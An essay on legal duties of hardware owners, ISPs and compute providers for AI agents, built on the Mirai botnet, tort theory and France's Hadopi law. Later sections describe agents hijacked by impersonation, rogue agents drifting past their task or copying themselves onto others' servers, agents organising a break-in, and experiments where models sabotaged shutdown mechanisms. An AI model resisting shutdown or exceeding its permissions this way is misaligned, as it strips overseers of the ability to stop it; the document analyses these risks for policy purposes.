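# Should owners of computing hardware bear duties for the AI agents that run on it?

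## Infected devices, AI agents and who controls the machines

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to choose and carry out a series of actions with little supervision. It may book a trip, repair software or, if misused, break into a company's network. The owner of the computer it runs on may have started the agent, rented the machine to a customer who started it, or not know it exists. Lawmakers have only begun to ask whether the owner should bear a duty for harm the agent causes in any of these cases. They have more experience with botnets, which are networks of infected machines controlled by someone other than their owners, and much of it comes from ordinary household devices.

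In November 2016 the security researcher Robert Graham bought a home security camera on Amazon for 55 US dollars, as Gizmodo Australia reported, and isolated it from the rest of his home network. Within 98 seconds of going online, according to SC Media's *Hacked in 98 seconds*, the camera had been taken over by a type of malware known as Mirai. Graham saw this happen because he was recording the camera's traffic to watch for it, but a household with the same camera would not have seen it. Its camera would have started probing the internet for other devices to infect, and on command it would have joined thousands of them in flooding a stranger's website with junk traffic. The household would not have chosen the attack or known about it, but nobody else could have unplugged the camera.

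### The Mirai botnet

*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) gives the fullest account of Mirai. The team followed it for seven months, mainly through a "network telescope", a block of 4.7 million unused internet addresses that should receive no legitimate traffic. Every Mirai probe had the same unusual feature in its header, so the team could distinguish it from other scanning with almost no error. The telescope logged 55.4 million addresses, but that total overstates the number of infected machines because internet service providers (ISPs) keep reassigning addresses. The team instead counted the machines that were scanning at the start of each hour, which gives a far lower and more believable number.

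Mirai spread simply by guessing passwords. An infected device sent probes to random addresses to find machines that accepted Telnet, an old protocol for remote login. When one answered, the malware tried ten username and password pairs, drawn at random from a built-in list of 62. These were mostly factory settings, such as "123456" for one brand of camera and "888888" for a video recorder. If a pair worked, the device sent the address and login to the attackers' server. A separate program then logged in, checked the processor type and installed the matching version of Mirai. The new copy deleted its own file, disguised its name, shut down any rival malware on the device and closed the route it had used to get in. It then waited for commands and probed for more devices to infect. Restarting the device removed Mirai, but the next probe could get in with the same password.

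Mirai's first scan came from a single hosting company's address on 1 August 2016. Once the botnet itself appeared, it grew to 11,000 devices within ten minutes and about 64,500 within twenty hours. It held between 200,000 and 300,000 through September, peaked at 600,000 at the end of November, and had shrunk to roughly 100,000 by late February 2017. The peak, which is the number people usually quote, was brief and came after the attacks that made Mirai famous. Most of the devices that Antonakakis and colleagues could identify were security cameras, video recorders and home routers, but they could determine a type or maker for fewer than a third of the responses they collected.

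The botnet was used mainly for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines send a target so much traffic that real visitors cannot get through. On the night of 20 September 2016, one such attack hit KrebsOnSecurity, the site of the journalist Brian Krebs, with 623 gigabits of traffic per second. That was 35 times the average of the 269 attacks on the site since 2012. The largest attack that Akamai, the company protecting the site, had previously seen was 363 gigabits per second, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2016). Krebs thought the motive was probably revenge, because he had just written about vDOS, a service that sold DDoS attacks, and some of the hostile requests contained a nickname of one of its owners. The attribution to Mirai is solid, since 96.4% of the 12,847 attacking addresses in Akamai's sample matched machines that the telescope had recorded scanning.

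Attackers also hit OVH, a large European hosting firm, during the same days. eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet* reported that traffic in the September attacks reached nearly one terabit per second.

On 30 September someone posted Mirai's source code on a hacker forum, and many people began running their own versions. Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 sets of control servers with no infrastructure in common, and dozens of new password lists. On 21 October one of these offshoots, apparently separate from the original botnet, attacked Dyn, which ran part of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. The attack disrupted Amazon, GitHub, Netflix, PayPal, Reddit and Twitter. Many of the same commands also aimed at PlayStation's servers, and the researchers concluded that the likely target was gaming rather than these other sites. Their evidence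 for Mirai's role in this attack is somewhat weaker, since only 71% of the attacking addresses matched addresses linked to Mirai, and other machines may have taken part.

The November peak came instead from a new variant that exploited a flaw in the protocol ISPs use to configure customers' routers remotely. From 26 November it spread among routers in Europe. Deutsche Telekom customers lost their connections, and the researchers cite a KrebsOnSecurity headline reporting 900,000 Germans offline. Deutsche Telekom patched the routers soon afterwards. Most of Mirai's activity was less well known. Between late September 2016 and the end of February 2017, its various controllers ordered 15,194 attacks on 5,046 targets, including a Liberian telephone company, Minecraft servers and a Russian cooking blog.

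Three Americans barely out of their teens, Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman, wrote Mirai. On 8 December 2017 they pleaded guilty to conspiracy to violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, the U.S. Department of Justice announced. The FBI had questioned Jha and White soon after Mirai appeared, while the men were renting out parts of the botnet to other criminals. They published the code in an attempt to distance themselves from it, KrebsOnSecurity (2018) reported. In September 2018 a court in Alaska sentenced each of them to five years' probation and 2,500 hours of community service, and ordered each to pay 127,000 dollars in restitution. Prosecutors had asked for leniency because of "substantial if not extraordinary levels of cooperation", and the community service was to include further work with the FBI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer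 (2018).

Catching Mirai's creators did not stop the code from spreading. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, tracked Mirai with their own network telescope until April 2018 and found later variants still spreading, by then mostly through devices' web-based settings pages. This matters more to the question of duties than the attackers' sentences do, because punishing an attacker leaves several hundred thousand machines as open as before, in the hands of people who have committed no crime.

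### Why owners had little reason to act

The owners of the infected devices bore almost none of the damage. On the day of the Krebs attack, Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam had 41.5% of the infected devices, while half of Mirai's targets over the following months were in the United States. Economists call this an externality, a harm that falls on someone who has no part in the decision that produces it. An owner in Bogotá who spent an evening securing a video recorder would have done all the work, while the benefit, too small to measure, would have gone to a journalist in another country.

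Owners also had little to notice. A camera has no screen to display a warning, and most infected devices scanned for other devices to infect at under 250 bytes per second, by a rough estimate that the researchers consider too low. Attacks used more bandwidth, but 623 gigabits per second spread over 300,000 devices is about two megabits per second each, similar to a video call, and some of the attacks on Dyn lasted 25 seconds.

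Graham's camera suggests that an owner who learned of an infection and wanted to help might achieve little. Solarquest, in *Surveillance camera compromised in 98 seconds*, reposted a news report in which Graham objected to the standard advice to change the default password, because nobody could change the Telnet password on this model. He recommended putting such devices behind a firewall, which is sound advice for owners who know what a firewall is. A forum repost about one product is thin evidence, but Çetin and colleagues describe the same difficulty in general terms. No public record links a device to its owner, there is no established channel for reaching that owner, and whoever sends a warning often cannot identify the infected device or explain how to repair it. When they interviewed customers whose connections had carried Mirai, they found people running anti-virus software on a PC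 to try to clean an infected camera.

So owners failed to act for at least three reasons. They had little incentive to, they did not know they had a problem, or they could not change a fixed password. A fine would address only the lack of incentive.

The German outage partly tests this reasoning, because the harm fell on the device owners and their provider, and the repair came fast. By 10 December, the European networks that had risen sharply in the ranking of infected networks had fallen back. Incentive doesn't fully explain the speed, since Deutsche Telekom also had an automatic update system, which most makers of cheap cameras lacked. Customers did very little of the work. Network operators seem to have made the big reductions elsewhere too. Between September and February, the number of bots on Telefónica Colombia's network, which had been the most infected in the world, fell by 98.5%,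 which Antonakakis and colleagues read as a possible sign of action by the company. Over 87% of the Mirai-infected addresses that Çetin and colleagues logged belonged to consumer broadband networks, so a fairly small number of ISPs connected most of the infected devices to the internet.

### What an agent consists of and where it can be stopped

With a Mirai bot, the machine and the program that did the damage were in one place. An AI agent is usually more spread out. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a model together with the parts that let it function, such as a memory and "scaffolding", the surrounding software that gives the model its task and handles its output. The agent acts by sending commands to tools, which are other software such as a search service or a mail account. The paper also distinguishes the agent from an agent *instance*,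 one running copy with its own user, history and set of tools. A single model may serve a vast number of instances at once, so switching it off to stop one that is emptying a bank account also stops the others, even if they are only drafting letters.

A model by itself can only produce output. When asked to send an email, it produces a request to send one, and the email goes out only if the program that holds the mail account carries out the request. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) builds on this point to argue that the program is conventional software, so conventional measures such as revoking a password, closing an account or cutting a connection will stop it whatever the model produces. The difficulty is that different firms generally run the program, the model and the tools. Perez lists six places where someone could halt a running agent.

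| Place | Who typically controls it | What a halt there leaves going |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The developer, or another firm that provides the model | Instructions it has already issued, which the program may still carry out |
| The interfaces to tools and services | The operator | The program, which may retry, pick another tool or find another route |
| The server on which the program runs | The operator or a cloud company | The model; someone can also start the program again elsewhere |
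| The servers on which the model runs | The developer, or another firm that provides the model | The program, with commands to its tools already on their way |
| The processors | A chip maker or a regulator | Whatever already runs, since export controls govern who acquires chips and not how they operate |
| The power supply | The electricity company or the data centre | Everything the agent has already set in motion elsewhere; the cut may also corrupt the logs |

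The operator in this table is whoever started the agent and gave it its task and permissions, who may not own the machine. Perez does not present the list as complete. In a note, he adds a seventh place, the channel through which agents talk to one another, after OpenAI's agents used one to organise a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. He also stresses that halting an agent at any point does not undo a payment already made or a message already sent.

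A bookkeeper might have an agent that pays invoices from her office PC, using a model that runs in a developer's data centre. Because she owns the PC, she can shut down the program's server and unplug it, and as the operator she can withdraw the agent's access to the bank. That gives her control over three of the six places where the agent can be stopped. If an intruder had instead installed the agent on her PC and supplied it with stolen logins, she could still unplug the PC, but she could not revoke access she never granted, and the intruder could restart the program on another machine within minutes. She would still own the hardware, but owning it would let her stop only one copy of one part of the agent.

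The owner can have more control if the agent uses an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. A sufficiently powerful computer can run both the program and the model, so the owner can stop both by switching it off, much as with the camera. No outside developer can cut off such an agent by refusing to answer its requests. An owner's duty is therefore most useful when the whole agent runs on the owner's hardware, which is also when other people have the fewest ways to stop it.

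### Hijacked agents, rogue agents and three kinds of duty

What anyone can fairly ask of the owner also depends on how the agent came to do harm. A *hijacked agent* is one that an outsider has taken over or installed on a machine without the owner's consent. An outsider can take over an agent without using malware. In a case Perez recounts, a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner and started giving orders, and the agent deleted its files, handed over its administrative privileges and shut itself down.

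A *rogue agent* acts against its operator's wishes without any outsider directing it. This can happen gradually. Perez reads the experimental evidence as showing that agents in realistic settings usually fail by drifting, taking one sensible-looking step after another until they have gone well past what anyone asked of them.

Both categories can apply to the same incident. If a rogue agent copies itself onto a stranger's server, its operator has a misbehaving agent, while the stranger has what amounts to an infection, like the owner of Graham's camera. Neither term covers an agent that does harm because its operator told it to. That is ordinary misuse, and it puts a compute provider, a firm that rents out its computers, in an awkward position when a paying customer has used its machines for crime.

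"Responsibility" here can mean different things, and proposals often don't distinguish between them. One is a duty to *prevent* harm, which applies before anything has gone wrong. For the camera, it would have meant changing the password or installing a firewall, and for an agent it might mean restricting what the program can access. This duty is reasonable only if the person can foresee the danger and has some way to reduce it, and many owners of Mirai-infected devices could do neither.

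A duty to *act once told* is much lighter. The owner needs no expertise and doesn't have to watch for problems, but must respond to a credible warning by restarting the device, unplugging it or withdrawing the agent's access. Somebody else has to find the machine, identify its owner and send instructions that an ordinary person can follow. Perez's main proposal combines preparation with response by requiring the parties who control the six places to maintain the ability to stop an agent there and to use it when ordered.

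A duty to *pay* applies after the damage is done. Legislators can limit it to careless owners or impose it regardless of fault, as many legal systems do for some dangerous activities. If a botnet uses 300,000 devices in one attack, each owner's share of the loss may be less than the cost of finding that owner. This problem does not arise when an agent empties an account from a single server, so in this respect liability may suit agents better than it suited cameras.

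### Three differences between a bot and an agent

Unlike Mirai, which no household wanted, many agents are on a machine because the owner put them there and finds them useful. Such an owner has chosen the software, granted it permissions and can be expected to know roughly what it is for, which strengthens the case for a duty to prevent. But the owner also has a motive to leave a suspicious agent running, since unplugging it may halt work such as payroll. Identifying who is responsible for an agent might also become easier. Chan and colleagues propose "identity binding", which would tie an agent or its actions to a person or company, much as a number plate ties a car to its keeper, with the option of showing the name only to authorised parties. The cameras that Mirai infected had no equivalent. An intruder's agent would presumably have no bound identity or a stolen one, so identity binding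 would mostly help to identify owners who were never hiding.

An agent may also run on several parties' machines at once. Mirai took its orders from a distant server, but each infected camera held everything it needed for scanning or flooding, and restarting a camera ended its part in the attack. With the bookkeeper's agent, each party can truthfully report that it has stopped its own piece while the activity continues elsewhere. A duty placed only on the owner of one machine may therefore fail to stop the activity even if that owner fully complies.

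An agent may also respond to attempts to stop it. Mirai defended itself only in ways its programmers had fixed beforehand, by hiding its name and killing rival malware, and it could not stop anyone from switching the device off. An agent with access to its owner's mailbox could, in principle, read the ISP's warning before the owner does. Perez cites more than 100,000 trials across thirteen models, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. In a benchmark of realistic, harmless-looking scenarios, the rate of resistance was about 16%. Perez grants that the test situations are artificial, that models often suspect a test, and that nobody has a base rate for real use. He concludes that a stop has to rest on controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or get around. Unplugging a camera meets that standard,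 but the owner of one machine has no equivalent control over an agent that has already copied itself to another.

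## Choosing which party should carry a duty

Makers could have reduced the damage Mirai did by giving each camera its own password, owners by putting cameras behind firewalls, and ISPs by cutting off the infected ones. To choose among them, a legislator needs to know who can see the problem, who can stop it, what stopping it would cost, and who already has a reason to act. A party that can stop the harm cheaply, and loses money whenever it fails to, will probably act without a law. A duty therefore makes the most difference when it falls on a party that could stop the harm cheaply but has no reason to.

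### The cheapest cost avoider

Much of this reasoning comes from *The Costs of Accidents*, a book by the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. Coleman's *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents* calls it the most important book of the past fifty years in tort theory, the study of when one person must compensate another for harm. Calabresi wanted courts to spend less effort on finding fault and to hold liable the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could prevent the harm at the lowest total cost.

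The total cost includes more than the price of the precaution. Pardolesi and Tassone explain in *Guido Calabresi on Torts* that Calabresi counted injuries and the effort of avoiding them as primary costs, the costs of spreading risk as secondary, and the costs of administering the system as tertiary. All three matter for cameras. If an ISP pays a claim that would ruin a household, each customer's bill rises by a few cents. A regulator can also inspect one maker far more cheaply than it can pursue 100,000 owners.

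The approach is weaker when nobody knows in advance who the cheapest avoider is. In *Least-Cost Avoidance*, Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa consider accidents that either of two parties could prevent, where neither can observe the other's costs. When one party takes care, both are less likely to be liable, so each gains from the other's effort and both do too little. A camera maker and an ISP could easily be in this position if a court chose between them only after an attack. That is a reason to assign duties beforehand, even if this sometimes means picking the party with higher costs.

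### How much care is enough

Courts that do look for fault need a way to decide how much care a party owed. The American judge Learned Hand supplied a well-known one in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a dispute over a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, carrying flour, lay at a New York pier with five other barges tied outside her. Two men working from a tug adjusted her lines badly, and all six barges drifted off. A tanker's propeller made a hole in the *Anna C*, and she sank. Two tugs with pumps were close enough to keep her afloat, but nobody knew she was leaking because her attendant had left the previous afternoon.

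Hand reasoned that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the size of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden is less than P multiplied by L. If there is a 1% chance of a €50,000 loss, for instance, the owner should take any precaution that would remove the risk for less than €500. The answer varies with circumstances. Hand thought the danger was greater in a crowded wartime harbour, but he also wrote that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison", and he required an attendant only during daylight working hours.

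He also assigned responsibility according to what each party could have prevented. The barge's owner bore none of the collision damage, because the attendant could not have prevented the breakaway; the tug's men would have ignored him. The owner did bear part of the loss from the sinking, because the attendant could have called for help afterwards.

If a camera is one of 300,000 used in an attack, L is a tiny share of the victim's loss, and even a modest precaution may cost more than it is worth. If an AI agent has access to a company's bank account, L could be the whole balance. Under the formula, the agent's operator must therefore take much more care than the camera's owner. But the formula doesn't rank the parties, and several of them can be negligent at once.

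### Who already has a reason to act

A party that could act at little expense may still not do so. *The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) observes that systems are especially likely to fail when the person guarding them is not the one who suffers from the failure. American banks generally had to refund a disputed card payment unless they could show that the customer was cheating, while British banks could usually insist that their cash machines were secure and the customer was mistaken or lying. The British banks nevertheless spent more on security and suffered more fraud, apparently because staff who could dismiss complaints became careless. The comparison is only suggestive, since the two countries' banks differ in many ways, but it shows that a party can spend heavily on security without spending the money well.

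Anderson and Moore also repeat the economist Hal Varian's observation that a consumer might pay 20 dollars for antivirus software to stop a virus from wiping their hard disk, but not to stop it from attacking Microsoft's website. The owners of Mirai-infected cameras likewise had little reason to pay to prevent attacks on others.

A British parliamentary committee concluded in 2007 that ISPs had no incentive to disconnect infected customers. Van Eeten and Bauer (2008), in *Economics of Malware*, disagreed after interviewing 57 professionals at ISPs, banks, software companies and other organisations. Every ISP they spoke to was making substantial efforts against malware, although no regulation required it. One reason was that infections lead to customer service calls, so preventing them saves money. A medium-sized ISP put the average cost at €8 for a call from a customer and €16 for a call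 to a customer, and others confirmed similar figures.

Pressure from other networks also mattered. At one ISP, fraudsters opened more than a thousand email accounts and sent so much spam that other providers began refusing all mail from its servers. About 30,000 customers called the ISP, which at €8 a call would come to €240,000. The ISP then spent millions on monitoring equipment and blocked the channel that infected machines use to send mail directly. The block cost nothing, but the ISP's commercial departments had resisted it for years.

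These incentives encourage ISPs to deal with infections, but they are often weak. The €16 call that makes an infection expensive also makes it expensive to warn the customer. One ISP found that outside complaints covered only a small percentage of the infected machines it could see. Van Eeten and Bauer acknowledge that some ISPs ignore complaints, and Tyler Moore judged in *The Economics of Cybersecurity* (2010) that the most common response to a report of an infection was to do nothing. A camera flooding a distant website probably puts even less pressure on its ISP than a spamming PC does, because the flood doesn't stop the ISP's other customers from sending mail.

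### The case for charging the intermediary

The law professors Lichtman and Posner (2004), in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable*, argue that ISPs should bear some liability for malicious code that their subscribers create or spread. They acknowledge that such indirect liability would be unnecessary in some cases. For example, if a delivery driver is easy to identify and can afford to pay for an accident, the driver and the employer can divide the risk by contract, whichever of them the law holds liable. The argument for holding the employer liable applies when the driver cannot pay or the parties cannot bargain.

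Malware authors are hard to find, and few could pay for the damage they cause. The restitution owed by the creators of the Mirai botnet was small compared with the disruption they caused. ISPs could in theory agree among themselves to pay for harm done by their subscribers, but they would have to keep renegotiating a huge number of contracts as threats changed.

Lichtman and Posner think ISPs have enough control to make liability useful, because an ISP can compare a customer's traffic with its usual pattern, much as a bank looks for signs of a stolen card, and then phone the customer or slow the connection. Liability would give the people with technical knowledge a reason to find the best method. It could also raise the price of risky services and so reduce their use, though Lichtman and Posner doubt that this effect alone would justify holding ISPs liable. Moore says they favour strict liability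 (liability without fault), but they expressly leave open the choice between that and negligence.

They don't think control alone justifies imposing a duty. A telephone company could deter crank calls by monitoring everyone's calls, but they think the loss of privacy and the interference with ordinary calls would outweigh the benefit. However, they would be sceptical of a firm that arranged its technology or contracts so that it could not detect wrongdoing. This could matter for compute providers, some of which may prefer not to know what their customers' agents are doing.

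The control argument is weaker for some agents than for cameras. An ISP can notice a camera that suddenly contacts thousands of addresses, but an agent making one fraudulent payment over an encrypted connection may look like any other bank customer. The bank, or the firm running the model, would be better placed to detect the fraud.

### Objections to intermediary liability

Critics of ISP liability worry first about over-blocking. Hamdani's *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?* (2002) argued that liable ISPs would exclude too many users because ISPs don't capture the full value of their users' online activity. Lichtman and Posner reply that restaurants also benefit their neighbours by drawing crowds, yet nobody proposes to exempt them from health inspections. They add that governments can subsidise internet access if liability makes it too expensive. They also argue that malware itself drives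 people offline, and does so less selectively than higher prices for risky customers would.

A subsidy addresses the concern about price better than the concern about mistakes, because it doesn't help a household that its ISP has wrongly cut off. Moore's proposal deals with wrongful disconnection more directly by guaranteeing that customers who cooperate with a clean-up keep their connection.

Surveillance is harder to avoid, because an ISP that looks for infections itself has to examine traffic. Lichtman and Posner suggest recording the size, timing and duration of communications but not their content, or recording only after something suspicious happens, and letting officials see the records only with a court order. Such records can still reveal a good deal about a household. A duty to respond to outside reports requires less monitoring. Van Eeten and Bauer found that some European ISPs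 already relied heavily on these reports because they read privacy law as restricting what they could monitor themselves.

Liability also weighs more heavily on small firms, which have fewer customers to share the cost of equipment, staff and lawyers. Moore raises a related concern that students might stop contributing to free software if a bug could lead to a lawsuit years later. He proposes giving ISPs immunity if they start cleaning up infected machines once notified, and charging them a fixed penalty for each infection they ignore, so courts would not have to estimate the harm done by one machine. Government and software companies would help pay for the clean-up, and the customer's share would be capped at about 20 dollars. A small ISP would still need someone to handle the reports, but it could predict its costs.

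The remaining worry is that everyone else will take less care once the ISP is liable. Lichtman and Posner accept that this would happen to some extent. They propose reducing or denying compensation to careless victims, as courts do with careless pedestrians hit by cars, and keeping careless users liable as well. ISPs could also require basic precautions in their contracts.

One of Moore's own figures suggests that consumers' precautions matter, although he thinks there is little more to expect from them. A security company found high-risk malware running on 8.21% of the American computers it scanned that had no antivirus software, but on only 1.64% of those that had it. People who install antivirus software may be more careful in other ways, so the software may not explain the whole difference. Still, PC owners seem to take some useful precautions that they might drop if another party carried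 the duty, many more than the owner of a camera with an unchangeable password could take.

National borders limit what these duties can achieve, since a Colombian duty on ISPs would mostly have protected Mirai's targets abroad. Lichtman and Posner propose that a group of major countries refuse internet traffic from states with poor rules, which would be an extreme way to deal with insecure cameras. They also make the more modest point that domestic ISPs can still filter some of the traffic from abroad.

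### A worked example with 100,000 cameras

The numbers in this example are invented, except the telephone call prices, which come from Van Eeten and Bauer. A maker plans to sell 100,000 cameras with the same factory password. If nobody acts, malware will infect half of them, and each infected camera will do €60 of harm to strangers, for a total of €3 million.

If owners carry the duty, the government sends each of them a letter, which costs €1. One owner in five then changes the password, which takes €10 worth of time and removes the risk. If the ISP carries the duty, it calls each of the 50,000 affected customers once (€16) and receives one call back from each (€8). Seventy percent of them then clean and secure their cameras before any harm occurs, which takes €10 worth of their time. If the maker carries the duty, it gives every camera a different password for €1 each, which prevents 90%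 of infections.

| Who carries the duty | Cost of precautions | Harm remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | €0 | €3,000,000 | €3,000,000 |
| Owners | €300,000 | €2,400,000 | €2,700,000 |
| The ISP | €1,550,000 | €900,000 | €2,450,000 |
| The maker, before sale | €100,000 | €300,000 | €400,000 |
| The maker, by recall after sale | €600,000 | €2,550,000 | €3,150,000 |

The maker is easily the cheapest cost avoider before the cameras go on sale. Suppose the cameras are already in people's homes and the maker cannot update them remotely. It has to recall them at €40 per returned camera, and only 15% of owners send theirs back. The recall then costs more than it saves, and the ISP becomes the best choice (last row).

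Different figures would change that result too. If each infected camera did €40 of harm instead of €60, the total with no duty would be €2 million. The ISP's duty would bring it to €2.15 million and the owners' duty to €1.9 million, so owners would be the best choice for cameras already sold. If the ISP could reach customers more cheaply, the answer would shift back toward the ISP. The method of reaching them matters as well as its cost. *Increasing the Impact of Voluntary Action Against Cybercrime* (Çetin, 2020) found that restricting infected customers' connections worked better against Mirai than emailing them.

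Hand's formula and Calabresi's test also give different results in this example. If an infection would do €60 of harm and has a 50% chance of happening, the expected loss is €30, so an owner who won't spend €10 to prevent it is negligent under Hand's formula. But a duty on owners achieves little because four in five ignore it, which counts against placing it on them under Calabresi's test.

### Several duties and one bill

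Parties other than the cheapest avoider may need duties too. Even with different passwords, 5,000 of the 100,000 cameras become infected. If the ISP also has to contact the affected customers, the total cost falls from €400,000 to €345,000. This extra duty is worthwhile only if the ISP can find the infected cameras for less than the €55,000 saved, which it might be able to do if it already monitors its network.

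Duties can also differ in kind, with safety rules applying before an accident and liability after it. Moore cites economic research that found the best results when the two operate together. Rules work poorly when regulators don't know what to require, and liability works poorly when defendants escape or cannot pay. Both problems are common in computer security, so each approach can make up for some of the other's failures.

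When several parties have failed in their duties, a court has to divide the loss among them. Under *joint and several liability*, the victim can collect the whole loss from any one party, which can then demand *contribution*, a payment from each of the others for its share. Lichtman and Posner recommend this for attacks that pass through many ISPs, since the victim needs to find and sue only one.

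In Carroll Towing, for example, the barge's owner could recover all the collision damage from the company that had chartered the tug, and the charterer could then seek half of it from the tug's owner. The charterer, the tug's owner and the barge's owner were each to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. But the law limited the tug owner's liability to a fixed fund, and if that fund ran out, the charterer would have to cover the shortfall.

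Under joint liability, if a court held a camera maker 60% responsible and an ISP 40% responsible for a €100,000 loss, the ISP might have to pay all of it and be unable to recover the maker's €60,000 because the maker was bankrupt. This is tolerable between large firms that can insure themselves, but it would be harsh on a household that owned a single infected camera. Legislators can instead limit each owner's liability to its own share. The choice matters even more for a hijacked agent, because the intruder is usually out of reach, and an owner or compute provider found partly at fault could have to pay the intruder's share under joint liability.

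## Duties placed on owners whose machine or connection was misused

No court seems to have held an owner negligent because an intruder used the owner's computer to attack someone else, though one American lawsuit came fairly close. On 1 February 2001, junk traffic flooded C.I. Host, a Texas web-hosting company with 90,000 customers. TaoSecurity's *Holding Owners of Compromised Computers Responsible* (2003) recounts that the company sued, alleging that the defendants had either carried out the attack or allowed someone else to. The defendants answered that they were themselves victims of a hacker. A Texas judge issued an order at C.I. Host's request, but the case never reached trial, so it did not resolve whether the owner of a hacked computer is liable to those attacked through it.

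### Suing the owner of a hijacked machine

Henderson and Yarbrough argued in *Suing the Insecure?* (2002) that owners should be liable. Their reasoning resembles Lichtman and Posner's about ISPs: some hijacked machines belong to organisations that could pay damages, which the attackers usually cannot, and ordinary negligence liability would give those organisations a reason to improve their security. But Heverly's *More Is Different* (2022) calls the outcome of such a lawsuit uncertain at best and "a complete guess at worst". The victim would have to show that the owner owed them a duty of care, took too little care, and thereby caused a kind of harm that negligence law compensates. Only the second of these, which Hand's formula addresses, is a fairly routine question.

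American law generally requires people not to create risks of physical harm to strangers, but it doesn't require them to protect strangers from someone else's crime unless an exception applies, such as a statute that imposes a duty or a relationship between the defendant and the victim or the criminal. A person who plugs in a camera with a factory password could come under either rule. The owner has a duty if plugging it in creates the risk. If the complaint is instead that the owner failed to stop a criminal, the victim needs an exception, and Heverly finds none that clearly fits. Some courts instead weigh several factors, including the relationship between the parties and the defendant's ability to take care. An owner in Bogotá has no relationship with a journalist in another country, which counts against a duty.

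Foreseeability is the next difficulty, and the nearest precedents concern cars stolen with the key in the ignition. Courts have disagreed about whether the careless owner is liable if the thief then injures someone. Californian courts looked for "special circumstances" and found them when someone left a 26-ton bulldozer unlocked and unattended, but not when someone left the keys in a car in an unattended lot. Heverly thinks a hijacked computer is further removed from its owner's conduct than any stolen car. He compares it to a car idling in the owner's driveway while an attacker hides underneath and throws rocks at distant strangers. The car still drives normally, and the owner has no sign that anyone is there.

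That comparison works for a household that doesn't know its camera is infected. It is much less convincing once an ISP has told the household, because a specific warning looks like a special circumstance. Negligence law might therefore support a duty to act on a warning even where it would not support a duty to prevent the infection.

Causation is harder for the victim to prove. Courts normally ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct, and an attack by 300,000 cameras would have succeeded without any one of them. When several causes merge, courts may instead ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. A Minnesota court applied this test in 1920 after two fires, one of them started negligently, joined and destroyed a house. Heverly mentions 5%, 10% or 20% of the attacking computers as possible thresholds, without choosing one.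 Even at 5%, an owner would need to have owned 15,000 of the cameras to be liable, which is more than any household owns.

Negligence law generally doesn't compensate people who lost money but suffered no physical harm. Heverly expects victims of flooding attacks to overcome this limit, because American courts have treated interference with a server as physical harm if it actually affected the server.

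These obstacles change when the hijacked machine runs an AI agent. If an intruder's agent empties a company's bank account from a single PC, causation is easy to show. But the company has lost only money and no server has failed, so the rule on economic loss may be a bigger obstacle than it was for Mirai's targets.

Heverly proposes dividing owners by how much computing and network power they control. Large owners would have a duty to secure their systems. Small owners would have that duty only where their machines played a significant part in the damage, which in practice means attacks on small targets. For owners in between, courts would use other doctrines to end weak cases early. He would also consider whether an owner is online for business. These rules would spare a household that might otherwise have to pay, under joint liability, for damage that millions of careless owners helped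 cause. Computing power is a reasonable measure of danger for flooding attacks but a poor one for agents, because an agent on a cheap laptop with a stolen banking login can do more damage than one on a rack of servers without it.

### France's duty to secure an internet connection

In 2009 French legislators avoided most of these difficulties by writing the duty into a statute. The law requires anyone with internet access to ensure that nobody uses the connection to pirate films, music or other protected works, so subscribers answer for relatives and for strangers on their Wi-Fi. Parliament created an agency, Hadopi, to enforce the duty, and the media regulator Arcom took over its work in 2022. No other country seems to have tested such a duty for so long on so many households.

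*Protecting copyright from piracy*, a summary by the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, describes the procedure, which the French call the graduated response. Copyright holders look for their works on peer-to-peer networks, where users share files directly, and report the internet addresses involved. The agency asks the ISPs which customers were using those addresses and emails those customers a warning. If it receives another report about a customer within six months, it can send a second warning by registered letter. After a further report within a year of that letter, it tells the customer that prosecution is possible and may pass the file to a prosecutor.

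The offence at the end of this procedure is "gross negligence" in securing the connection. It carries a fine of up to €1,500, or €7,500 for a company, according to Arcom's *Les enjeux et les différents instruments de lutte contre le piratage* (2025). Prosecutors don't have to prove who shared the film. If they can prove it, they may charge that person with counterfeiting, which carries up to three years in prison and a €300,000 fine.

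Very few subscribers reached the third stage of Hadopi's warning process. Copyright holders made more than 19 million reports in Hadopi's first three years, according to Iptegrity's *Hadopi turns three*. The agency passed only 7.7 million of them to ISPs, apparently because many concerned the same subscribers, and the ISPs could not match 12% of those to a customer. A ministerial answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of France's parliament, gives 2,640,490 first warnings and 270,673 second warnings between October 2010 and January 2014. Only 959 files reached the third stage, or about one for every 2,750 first warnings. TorrentFreak (2017) reported that the courts had made 583 decisions by late 2017, of which 189 were criminal convictions and the rest were small fines, cautions and similar measures.

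At first a court could also suspend the subscriber's connection. Iptegrity counted a single disconnection. The June 2013 order for it proved unenforceable, according to *Hadopi, perhaps the world's worst copyright law*, and the government then dropped the penalty.

Arcom nevertheless considers the warnings a success. It reports that at each stage 75% of warned subscribers do not reoffend, and that the number of people using peer-to-peer networks for piracy fell from 8.3 million in 2009 to 1.3 million in 2025. The fall is weak evidence, because pirates were moving anyway to streaming and direct downloads, which the warnings don't cover. By 2025, 80% of pirates used those methods. Arcom accepts that this shift may also explain part of the drop in reports from copyright holders, from more than 14 million in 2018 to 2.3 million in 2024.

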